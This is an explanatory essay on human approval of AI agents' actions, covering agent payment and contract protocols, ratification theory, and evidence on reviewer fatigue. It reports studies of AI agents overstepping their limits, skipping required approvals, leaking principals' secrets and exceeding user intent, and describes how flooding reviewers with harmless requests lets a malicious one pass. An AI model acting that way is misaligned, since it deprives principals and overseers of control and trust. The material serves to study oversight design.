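Anyone can define a new limit, such as "refundable fares only". A seller whose software doesn't recognise it must treat the check as failed, and can then ask Lena to approve the order herself. This is a sensible default because it stops sellers from ignoring limits they can't check. But until most sellers supported the new limit, Lena would often be asked to approve orders on her phone.

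A seller can also ask the buyer for approval when it is unsure what she wants. In AP2's concert example, a seller with three suitable kinds of seat may ask the buyer to choose, or may just sell the cheapest. The seller therefore decides whether to consult the buyer, even though it has the least interest in doing so. An airline that profits from non-refundable fares has little reason to interrupt a sale to ask whether the buyer wants a refundable one.

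Lena might not have noticed the term even if she had approved the exact order. AP2's documentation includes a sample confirmation screen for a $150 rabbit that lists its name, quantity, price and total. If the seller's signed order also ruled out returns, the buyer's signature would cover a term that the screen had not shown. A better screen could display the refund policy prominently, but no one can tell from a valid signature alone which screen the buyer saw.

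The first version of AP2 listed likely disputes in a table. In one, the agent picks the wrong item and the user approves it anyway. In another, the agent breaks the user's signed instructions. Lena's fare fits neither case, because the agent obeyed every limit and still bought something she may not have wanted. AP2 leaves such disputes to card networks and other bodies, and agency law governs whether the term binds her.

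### How an agent finds the seller's terms

In June 2026, the AAA and Integra Ledger, a blockchain company for the legal industry, launched the Legal Context Protocol (LCP). AP2 records what the user allowed, while LCP records the legal terms that came with the purchase.

A seller that uses LCP puts a small file at a fixed place on its website. Four Pillars reports that the published format requires only one entry in this file, a link to the seller's terms. An agent can therefore find the terms without searching the site. An early draft, then called Agent Legal Context, also required a version number, a fingerprint of the terms and a link to a record-keeping service.

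The fingerprint is a short string that software computes from the document. As in ADRP's log, it exposes any later change. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, the agent downloads the terms before it pays and compares their fingerprint with the one quoted for the deal. The payment record includes the fingerprint, and each side keeps its own copy of the terms.

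If the airline later claimed that different terms applied, Lena could compute the fingerprint of her copy and show that it matched the one in the payment record, without having to trust the airline's files. This works only if somebody has kept a copy, because nobody can reconstruct a document from its fingerprint.

### How the agent accepts them

Version 1.4 of the Legal Context Protocol, a draft from before the launch, describes four levels of use. At the first level, the agent finds the terms and agrees to them simply by going ahead. The second level adds the fingerprint. At the third, the agent digitally signs its acceptance of a particular document, and at the fourth, the file also links to services such as arbitration or escrow. Quicklizard's *The Legal Context Protocol*, published after the launch, describes the same four levels.

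A seller can require signed acceptance of its terms, as a sample file in the Legal Context Protocol (LCP) draft does. This would give the airline excellent evidence that Lena's agent accepted the no-refund rule, but the signature could be the agent's alone. In that case, Lena would have approved a budget through AP2 but not the terms her agent accepted through LCP.

It is unclear whether LCP ever pauses a decision for a person's approval. PYMNTS reports that it stops high-value or unfamiliar purchases until somebody signs off, but the American Arbitration Association (AAA) describes it as an audit trail that does not slow or block a deal. The AAA's account fits the draft better, since the draft lets an agent supply the required signature. Any pause for a human would probably have to come from the buyer's own software or from a payment protocol such as AP2.

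### Twelve thousand deals in a weekend

A buyer's software could use the fingerprints to decide when to pause. In the American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, Bridget McCormack describes a hypothetical manufacturer whose misconfigured purchasing agent accepts a clause that makes the manufacturer pay for claims against its suppliers, including claims that arise from the suppliers' own conduct. Over one weekend, the agent completes 12,000 deals with hundreds of suppliers. On Monday the staff accept the goods and pay the invoices, which ratifies most of the deals before anyone reads the clause.

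LCP would make that clause easy to prove. By itself, this might mainly help the suppliers, whom the clause favors. The manufacturer would be better protected if it checked the terms beforehand, and fingerprints would make this much easier.

Suppose each of 300 suppliers uses one standard document. The manufacturer's lawyers read each document once and list the fingerprints of those they accept. The agent can then buy under any listed document without asking, but must escalate any other deal. The lawyers do 300 reviews instead of 12,000, and the number doesn't rise when the same suppliers make more deals. A new AP2 limit could contain the list so that the agent couldn't bypass it, although neither protocol appears to define such a limit yet.

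This is probably the most useful thing LCP could do for human sign-off, but it depends on sellers reusing their terms. A supplier who corrects a typo creates a new fingerprint and triggers another review. The American Arbitration Association also expects some agents to negotiate or generate terms for individual deals. If they all did, the lawyers would again have 12,000 reviews to do.

Approving a document also doesn't mean approving every choice made under it. Lena's airline might use one document for both fares, with a rule for each, so she could approve the document and still disagree with her agent about which fare to buy.

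### Small disputes

An early draft, Agent Legal Context's *Dispute Resolution*, would have let sellers settle small disputes automatically. The seller would set a threshold, such as $1,000, and a program would apply prewritten rules to disputes below it. The seller would have to disclose the arrangement and the threshold in its terms. Larger disputes, and any the program failed to settle, would need a route to a human-led process.

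Under that draft, an airline could have written the rule "no refund after booking" and had a program apply it to Lena's $900. The program would settle the dispute instantly, but only by applying the term that Lena says she never accepted. Disclosing the terms would do little to protect her if only her agent had read them. The draft also allowed agents to file disputes for their principals, whereas ADRP allows only the principal or a delegate to file.

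The later draft's advice on disputes omits the automatic threshold. Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* instead offers sellers a choice of options, including arbitration, mediation, escrow and reputation systems. For large numbers of cheap purchases, it suggests that a program compare what the seller promised with what arrived, before or around the time of payment, because a formal dispute afterwards would cost more than it is worth. McCormack said in May 2026 that the protocol would not require sellers to include any dispute clause.

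### Limits and evidence of use

LCP's backers acknowledge that its scope is narrow. McCormack said it does not fix hallucinations or other model errors, or settle whether an agent had authority to make a deal. The American Arbitration Association adds that LCP only proves what the agreement was and doesn't make it enforceable.

The American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* lists four things people need to establish about an agent's deal: who is behind it, whom the agent acts for, what the parties agreed to, and what authority the agent had. LCP mainly covers the agreement, while AP2 covers only those limits on the agent's authority that a program can check.

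Both protocols should handle large numbers of purchases well, because programs can check each purchase separately. AP2 also lets one signature cover many purchases, such as one a month for a year. But it does not yet specify how one shopping agent could pass a mandate to another, which could matter if agents start hiring other agents for parts of a task.

There is little evidence that people use either protocol. The sample agents in AP2's documentation work with mock payment providers, and AP2's developers expect it to become critical "in the near future", when users delegate purchases to agents. The AAA's launch statement lists Google, IBM, Wayfair and others as founding contributors, but doesn't give the number of sellers or transactions. LCP files are public and always in the same place, so anyone could count the sellers that have one, but nobody seems to have published a count.

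## When negotiators must bring the deal home for approval

Lena signed her mandates before her agent bought anything. Treaty negotiators and union bargaining teams usually need ratification afterwards, from people at home.

### A rejected contract and an approved treaty

At the start of December 2026, striking members of the City of Portland Professional Workers Union (CPPW) rejected a tentative agreement with the city. About 83% voted against it, according to OPB's *Portland union rejects deal, continuing longest strike in city history* (2026). The union announced that the strike would continue into its 25th day (CPPW, 2026).

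Negotiators usually try again after a rejection, but the next deal can fail too. Workers at the business jet maker Bombardier have turned down two tentative deals, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bombardier workers reject second tentative deal, setting stage for ‘pressure tactics’* (2026).

In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty. American officials used this rule in the 1970s when they negotiated with Panama over the canal. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) recounts that the Secretary of State told the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to find the treaty acceptable. President Carter also warned Panama's leader that further American concessions would put approval at risk. In 1978 the Senate approved each of the two treaties by 68 votes to 32. That was one vote more than necessary, so the risk was real, but this doesn't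 prove that the warnings changed the terms.

### Only deals that would pass at home

Putnam describes such talks as a game on two levels. At Level I, the negotiators bargain with each other. At Level II, each side's people decide whether to accept the result. He calls the deals that a side's people would accept that side's win-set, and the negotiators can succeed only if the two win-sets overlap.

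For Ruth and Omar, the overlap is the same as the bargaining zone, from her 60 dollars to his 100. Putnam's account becomes useful when the voters' goals differ from the negotiator's or from one another's.

A small win-set makes a deal less likely but can improve its terms, because the negotiator can credibly say that a worse offer would fail at home. The voting rule affects the size of the win-set. Putnam shows that a side may get a better deal by requiring a larger majority, but that requiring unanimity may eliminate the overlap between the win-sets.

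Approval also depends on how badly off voters would be without a deal. Since they can't edit the agreement, they compare it with having none rather than with the deal they would have liked. Putnam expects workers in two-income households to be readier to strike than sole breadwinners, for example. A yes-or-no vote also gives considerable power to whoever drafts the deal. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) similarly argues that an AI system that selects and frames a manager's options can gain real authority even if the manager keeps formal sign-off.

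Disagreement at home can sometimes make a deal easier. Suppose 45 of 100 union members would accept only deal A, 45 would accept only deal B, and ten would accept either. Either deal would then pass with 55 votes. If those ten preferred B, the members would choose B over A in a vote and might instruct their negotiators to accept nothing else. The negotiators would then have to refuse A, even though the members would have ratified it. A mandate can rule out acceptable deals in this way, which is an argument for approval afterwards.

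When ratification fails, the negotiator unintentionally breaks a promise, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. The other side may struggle to tell this from deliberate cheating. Unless the other side could check, an AI agent could falsely claim that its principal had refused a deal when it had never asked.

### Why a negotiator may want less authority

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, had already explained how a negotiator can gain from limited authority. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a company, and its board has authorised an agent to pay up to $16,000. The board can't meet again for several months. If the seller knows this, demanding $18,000 is pointless, and the seller has to choose between $16,000 and no sale. An agent with full authority might have paid more.

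Union leaders can do something similar before wage talks. If they persuade their members that anything much below $2 an hour would be a failure, management may believe that the leaders couldn't get $1.60 approved even if they wanted to.

The tactic works only if the other side knows about the limit and believes that nobody will change it. It can also backfire, as Ruth's and Omar's stubborn instructions did. If the seller is just as firmly committed to $19,000, there is no sale. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, builds on Schelling's idea with a formal model in which backing down carries a penalty. In the model, bargainers who are familiar with each other agree at once, but delay is also possible.

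Historians and political scientists have questioned how well these theories fit real diplomacy. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that Schelling misrepresented the bargaining over Cuba and Vietnam that he used as examples. *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne, 2011) uses archival research to challenge Putnam's account. These objections concern how leaders behave and do not undermine the finding that a credible veto affects a simple price negotiation.

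### What a veto does to the price

An even split of Ruth and Omar's bargaining zone puts the bicycle at 80 dollars. Suppose Omar pays from a joint account and his wife, Nadia, has to approve the purchase. Everyone knows she will refuse any price above 75. The zone shrinks to between 60 and 75, and an even split gives 67.50. Omar saves 12.50 because Nadia cares less about the bicycle than he does.

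This works because Nadia would refuse. If Omar were the one signing off, Ruth could reason that he would rather pay 80 than lose a bicycle worth 100 to him, and she might ignore his threat to refuse. So sign-off by the person who wants the deal gives little bargaining power on its own.

A hidden limit is much less useful. Suppose Ruth knows only that Nadia's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 65 to 95, and she makes one final offer. At a price p she gains p − 60 if Nadia approves, and the chance of that is (95 − p) / 30. Her average gain is

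(p − 60) × (95 − p) / 30.

This is highest halfway between 60 and 95, at 77.50. Nadia refuses if her limit is below that, which happens with probability

(77.50 − 65) / 30 ≈ 42%.

Every failed deal would have been worthwhile, because even a limit of 65 is above Ruth's 60. Ruth could guarantee a sale by asking for 65, but she would gain only 5 dollars, compared with an average of about 10 at the higher price. The failures are concentrated among the least valuable deals, so they eliminate about 23% of the possible gains rather than 42%, assuming the bicycle is worth Nadia's limit.

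If Ruth could see the limit and asked for exactly that amount, no deal would fail. Omar would pay 80 on average and gain 20 by his own valuation. With the limit hidden, he gains 22.50 in 58% of cases, or about 13 on average. Ruth would also gain from seeing the limit, but she can't trust Nadia to tell her what it is, because Nadia has every reason to say 65. Further offers after a refusal would save some deals, but they would also give Nadia a reason to refuse the first offer.

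### A thousand signatures

Many deals need more than one person's approval. If each of n signatories independently approves with probability 99%, the chance that they all approve is 0.99ⁿ. This is about 37% for 100 signatories and about 0.004%, or one deal in 23,000, for 1,000. For 1,000 signatories to have a 90% chance of approving unanimously, each could refuse only about one deal in 9,500.

Real signatories do not decide independently, and this can help deals pass. If all 1,000 refused the same 1% of deals and approved the rest, 99% of deals would pass. Shared judgments made Kota's AI panels less useful, but here they would make unanimity easier.

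But 99% may be too optimistic when people can gain from refusing, the problem behind Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem. Signatories can also demand something in return for their support. *Hawks, Doves, and Arms Control* (2018) argues that presidents with dovish reputations have trouble winning domestic support for arms reductions, and can overcome this by giving informed legislators something in exchange for their endorsement. A deal may survive one such demand, but if 1,000 signatories each held out for a dollar, they would block any deal worth less than $1,000 to the other side.

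The usual remedies all give up some individual control. The table assumes 1,000 people, or their representatives, who each approve with probability 99%:

| Rule | Chance of passing | What each person gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone must approve | 0.004% | Nothing |
| Ten representatives must all approve | 90% | Their own decision on the deal |
| Two-thirds must approve | Almost 100% | The power to refuse alone |
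| The deal passes unless someone objects | 0.004% if everyone opposed objects | Protection if they don't respond |

Representatives have more time to study a deal than 1,000 busy people would. But they are also agents with their own interests, so the people they represent need some way to replace them.

A two-thirds rule stops one person from blocking the deal, and it makes the outcome depend heavily on average opinion. If each of the 1,000 people approves with probability 70%, the deal passes about 99% of the time, but at 60% it almost never passes. Whichever way the vote goes, the losing side has to accept the result. Any Portland workers who voted for the agreement still went without a contract.

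Treating silence as consent keeps a deal from failing just because someone misses the deadline. Suppose 100 people all like a deal, but each has a 5% chance of not replying in time. If the deal needs every signature, it passes only 0.6% of the time, but if silence counts as approval, it always passes. The rule doesn't help with real disagreement, since one objection still blocks the deal. A group could require objections from, say, a tenth of its members to block a deal, but that again takes away the individual's veto. Someone who never saw the notice can also end up with a deal they would have refused, like Ruth on her four-day holiday under ADRP.

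### AI negotiators that have to ask

The arithmetic of prices and signatures is the same whether people or AI agents negotiate, but Schelling's advantage may not carry over to agents. The company board in his example couldn't meet for months, whereas Omar can sign a new mandate on his phone in seconds. If Ruth's agent expects him to, it has little reason to treat the old limit as final. Omar could lock himself out of changing the limit, but he would lose deals whenever he had set it too low.

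Some evidence suggests that delegating to software can act as a commitment. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, reports that delegation prevents people from changing course during a game in response to what others do. But after one set of experiments, most participants said they would rather play the game themselves. Nobody appears to have tested whether an AI agent gets a better price when the other side knows that a human must approve the deal.

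Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested whether agents ask for approval when they should by giving them both an approval threshold and a reservation price. In one scenario, an agent negotiates a $5,450 hospital bill for a patient called Ethan. It may agree to pay up to $2,650 on its own, must ask him before agreeing to more, and may never go above $3,600. A simple program plays Ethan and approves any offer within his limit. Asking him uses one of the agent's ten turns.

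Liu ran 17 open-weight models, none of them among the most capable, through 1,435 scenarios each. Agents agreed to a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2% to 23% of negotiations, depending on the model. When the principal tightened the limit partway through, 13% of the agreements reached afterwards met the old limit but not the new one. Overall, in 48% of agreements the agent broke at least one of its duties to respect limits, ask permission and keep secrets.

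Most of this was avoidable. A rule-based agent that Liu wrote with some inside knowledge of the scenarios reached the right outcome without a breach 92% of the time, compared with 75% for the best model. In a test on one model, a program that checked binding steps cut the share of negotiations with skipped approvals from 12% to 2%. The program didn't check messages, so it didn't stop the model from revealing private information.

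Depending on the model, agents leaked their principal's limit to the other side in 2% to 80% of negotiations. Liu's scripted opponent then offered exactly that amount, and when the rule-based agent disclosed its limit, its gains fell to zero. This is consistent with Schelling's advice that negotiators make their limits visible, because he meant a different kind of limit. His buyer revealed a binding limit of $16,000 on a house worth $20,000, while Liu's agents revealed the worst price their principals would accept. An agent that needs approval can say so without revealing what its principal would approve.

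The opponents in Liu's study also sometimes invented a law or policy that capped what they could offer. This had no measurable effect on how often agents did their job properly. It was a poor test of Schelling's idea, though, because the opponents kept making the same concessions as before, which undermined their claim to be capped.

Real people may refuse a good deal, although Ethan never did. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played Qian and colleagues' chip-trading game in groups of three. In one version, an AI adviser recommended each move, and the player could accept, change or ignore it. In another, players could hand their turn to an AI delegate whose moves they could not veto. When asked which kind of help they would want in future, 44% chose the adviser and 19% chose the delegate.

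Earlier groups without AI had achieved about 54% of the possible gains. Access to the delegate raised this by about eight percentage points, though the improvement was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The adviser made almost no difference. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap between the two to a "human filter", because players often replaced the AI's proposals with more cautious trades of their own. Players had only 60 seconds per turn and spent about ten of them waiting for the adviser. People with more time might use a veto better, and a single vote on a finished deal would give them fewer chances to interfere.

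Zhu and colleagues suggest letting the AI act unless its user objects within a set time. That would let users keep their veto without having to approve every move, but they haven't tested it.

A veto is still valuable when an agent knows little about its principal. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of the company's employees after a short chat with each. The agents' rankings of ten books matched the employees' own rankings on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but an agent choosing between two books would still often pick the one the employee liked less.

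None of this evidence covers deals that need hundreds of signatures. Liu's agents each had one principal, and Zhu and colleagues' groups had three people. The closest evidence on larger groups comes from *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026), in which simulated users had shared tasks, such as a group food order. Results were worse in all four environments when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone, and some agents stalled more as teams grew. Naming a team leader and stating clear priorities helped when the agents shared a budget, which modestly supports using representatives.

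## Can people review decisions at this volume?

Ethan, the simulated patient in Liu's tests, had one hospital bill to approve, but programmers who work with coding agents may have to approve hundreds of actions a day. Their habits are probably the best evidence of what happens to human sign-off when there are many requests.

### What programmers do with approval prompts

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

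If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. To test whether people notice the bad ones, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

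The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, because they weren't working on their own code. The fall from 17% to 5% may also be partly because people who click without reading reach 50 prompts sooner. Still, users would have to catch such commands at almost four times the testers' rate to catch half of them.

Many users stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong.

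For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the survey respondents, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect agents, but 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approve by default. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

Interrupting is a reasonable strategy for code, because a programmer can watch the agent and usually restore an earlier version of a file. It would work less well for deals, because a buyer may not be able to cancel a purchase and no one can watch a thousand negotiations at once. Even with code, approving everything can do damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those the actions were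 approved automatically, and in 31 the prompts didn't make clear what the command would do, with some reports involving both problems.

### How many reviewers a million agents would need

Suppose a million shopping agents each make ten deals a day with sellers, and 1% of the deals lead to a dispute. The number of disputes per day is

1,000,000 × 10 × 0.01 = 100,000.

Reviewing 100,000 disputes a day at six minutes each takes 10,000 hours, or an eight-hour day for 1,250 reviewers. If a reviewer costs $50 an hour, each review costs $5 and the total is $500,000 a day. Spread over 10 million deals, that is 5 cents per deal, which a large marketplace could probably afford. The staff could shrink to about 660 if AI panels settled the same share of disputes as in Kota's prediction-market study.

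Approving every deal in advance would take far more work. At six minutes each, ten million approvals a day would need 125,000 full-time reviewers, or an hour a day from each of the million principals. Few people would want an agent that took up an hour of their day, so most would presumably spend much less than six minutes on each request.

Even with 1,250 reviewers for the disputes, each would have to decide 80 cases a day. Anthropic's testers were catching only about one dangerous command in twenty after 50 prompts. Disputes should hold reviewers' attention better than permission prompts, so accuracy may fall more slowly, but a marketplace would have to measure this before relying on its reviewers.

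### Do experts defer too?

People whose job is to judge evidence can also defer to a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

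| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The suggestions were simulated, and a real product that was wrong 30% of the time might quickly lose its users' trust. But a more reliable system could make users defer even more, because they would have fewer chances to learn that it makes mistakes.

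In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), crowdworkers checked emissions figures, some of them deliberately wrong, that they believed an AI system had supplied. According to the summary in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong figure if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. An approval screen with a single button for yes and a form to fill in for no would therefore encourage reviewers to approve decisions they should reject.

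*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found less deference when it compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public on an identification task. People switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. In both samples, they more often made the opposite mistake of ignoring correct advice. But these participants had given their own answer before they saw the AI's, which may have reduced their deference. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which making people decide first reduced over-reliance. This supports asking arbitrators to write a provisional decision before they read an AI's analysis.

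Specialists with time to check can also review AI output well. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical AI system. Cardiologists working with AMIE usually noticed these hallucinations and made fewer errors overall. However, they were examining difficult cases in their own field, which is very different from approving dozens of purchases a day.

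### When a review is worth its cost

Since nobody can review everything carefully, an organisation needs a rule for what to escalate. Let p be the probability that a decision is wrong, L the loss if it is, c the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and k the cost of the review. Reviewing the decision saves p × L × c on average, so it is worthwhile when

p × L × c > k, which means L > k / (p × c).

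With a $5 review, a 1% error rate and a reviewer who catches 80% of errors, the threshold is

5 / (0.01 × 0.8) = $625.

If the reviewer is tired and catches only 20%, it rises to $2,500. The catch rates of Anthropic's testers would push it higher still:

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Review if the loss could exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80% | $625 |
| Tired | 20% | $2,500 |
| Anthropic's testers, on average | 13.6% | About $3,700 |
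| Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts | About 5% | About $10,000 |

L is what a mistake would cost, which can be very different from the price. If Lena's agent books the wrong $900 flight but the fare is refundable, she loses a few minutes. A $50 subscription could cost her thousands if its terms make her liable for someone else's losses. The error rate also varies. If a program flags a deal as unusual and the chance of an error is 10%, an alert reviewer should check the deal if the possible loss is above $62.50. ADRP's $1,000 line between AI and human panels doesn't account for either the cost of a mistake or the chance of one.

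The formula leaves out the money lost when a reviewer wrongly blocks a good deal. Suppose the reviewer rejects 10% of good deals, each worth $50 to the principal. These rejections add 0.99 × 0.1 × $50 = $4.95 to the average cost of a review and nearly double the alert reviewer's threshold, to about $1,240.

The catch rate also depends on the escalation threshold, because lowering it gives the same people more to review. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with 125 actions by coding agents. The simulated reviewer was perfect for the first 25 reviews, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When the system escalated everything, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. The best policy escalated 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through.

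Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue instead of measuring it, so the percentages are only illustrative. But the simulation suggests a way to attack a review system. An attacker who first sent 50 harmless requests got a malicious one through 40% of the time when the system escalated 88% of routine actions. The same attack failed when the system escalated only 26%.

### Why limits must apply to running totals

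With a threshold of $625, an agent could make 1,000 deals that each put $600 at risk, and nobody would review any of them. Taken singly, none is worth a $5 review, because

0.01 × 600 × 0.8 = $4.80.

But suppose all 1,000 deals contain the same clause, and the clause has a 1% chance of being harmful. One review could then prevent the whole loss, saving 0.01 × $600,000 × 0.8 = $4,800 on average. The threshold should therefore apply both to each deal and to the total at risk since the last review.

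The principal also needs a total across all sellers, because a seller could avoid review by splitting a $6,000 order into ten parts and sending them from ten accounts. Some losses would be too small for any principal to notice. If a fault in a popular agent costs each user $2.50 per deal, a user who makes ten deals a day loses $25 a day, and a million such users lose $25 million. Only the marketplace or the company that supplies the agent is likely to see the combined loss.

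Harm can accumulate without any money changing hands. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that an agent that has read confidential material may need to lose permission to send messages outside the company, even if each action is acceptable alone. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoices into a file and then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so someone who sees only that request has no reason to refuse.

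### Green's case against relying on human oversight

An organisation that requires sign-off may not know how many errors its reviewers catch. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some relied on officials' discretion to override the algorithm, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that most research finds people unable to provide the oversight that any of these approaches requires. They follow bad advice, and when they override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse.

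His second criticism is that such rules make a bad system look safe. Suppose a company expects its purchasing agent to make 1,000 serious errors a year and assumes that sign-off will catch 80% of them, leaving 200. If its reviewers catch only 13.6%, 864 will get through. The company might never have adopted the agent if it had expected that many.

Green adds that oversight rules shift blame to the person at the end of the process. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy investigation. A marketplace could similarly blame Ruth for clicking "approve" when her agent makes a bad deal, although the marketplace designed the screen and decided how many requests she would get.

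The evidence Green reviewed mostly concerns tools that predict something about a person, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Errors in a purchase may be easier to spot. Sign-off can also serve other purposes besides catching errors. Nadia's veto got Omar a better price for the bicycle, and would have even if she never noticed a mistake. Green's argument against sign-off as a safety measure is still strong. In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, for example, the arbitrator's signature did not stop five false authorities from getting through.

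Green still wants people involved. He proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to use the algorithm. A marketplace or regulator could demand the same kind of evidence for AI agents before counting human sign-off as a safeguard.

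### Automated checks before human review

The best-supported remedy is a second check by a different AI system. Anthropic gave the testers' dangerous commands to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block each action. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers had caught six of the 116 it missed, so the two checks together would have caught 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone.

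Anthropic made this system, called auto mode, the default for Claude Code's individual and team subscribers in August 2026. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer one. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it has to go back to the user. A suspicious pattern can therefore trigger escalation even if no single action is worth much.

Anthropic sells the product, and its testers may have been unusually careless. The classifier also did less well in an earlier test, where Anthropic reported that it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly counted it as something the user had agreed to. Deals are likely to raise the same problem. A program can easily detect that Lena's fare is non-refundable, but not whether she would have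 accepted that. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

Under the escalation rule, an automated check that costs one cent and catches 89% of errors is worthwhile for any possible loss above about $1.12. Adding a $5 review by someone like the testers, who caught only six of 1,053 errors that the classifier missed, would be worthwhile only for losses above about $88,000. If a careful specialist could catch 80% of the remaining errors, the threshold would be about $5,700. After a good automated check, it makes sense to have fewer human reviews and assign them to people who can do them well.

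A second human reviewer would help less than these figures might suggest. Two tired people who each catch 20% of errors would together catch

1 − 0.8² = 36%,

at twice the cost, and only if their mistakes are independent. They would catch fewer if each assumed that the other was reading carefully.

### Better summaries and fewer prompts

Hossain and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions when they see more than the agent's next step. They assigned 80 volunteers to four approval screens, 20 to each. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

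| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| User's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

For the invoice file, reviewers saw a summary saying that the attachment contained raw invoice data and would go to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, first the exact details of the action and then the instructions and the log. The extra gain from the summary could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference ran from about 20 points better to 4 points worse. In real use, perhaps one request in a hundred is unsafe, rather than one in two as in the study, so reviewers would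 have less reason to be suspicious.

Longer explanations are not a safe substitute. *Trusting the Tool* cites experiments in which explanations made people rely on AI too much, and others in which explanations helped because the answer was easy to check. A summary should therefore link each claim to the record behind it, as Hossain and colleagues' screen did.

Another approach is to ask people for approval less often. One way to do this is to run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can act freely without affecting anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. With the same reduction, a reviewer who had 80 requests a day would have about 13. But a payment has to leave the sandbox to have any effect, so for deals the nearest equivalent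 may be a period in which the buyer can cancel.

### Reviewing rules instead of cases

People could also approve a plan or a general rule and leave the individual decisions to a program. They seem to look at plans more closely. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rate doesn't show that users catch more dangers when they review plans.

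The direct evidence on rules that users set in advance is discouraging. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused each action, while another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money.

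People who set rules blocked the seven actions about 20 percentage points less often than people who decided case by case. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, so they still made most decisions themselves, and they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% in the case-by-case group. Setting rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 11 but didn't reliably save time.

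Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. In the case-by-case group, 88% allowed the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended. A "never" rule blocked all 31 of the unrequested actions it covered, but people rarely chose one. Rules may work better when specialists write them, as with the lawyers who list acceptable contract terms for a purchasing agent, but Yan's experiment did not test this.

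### Checking the reviewers

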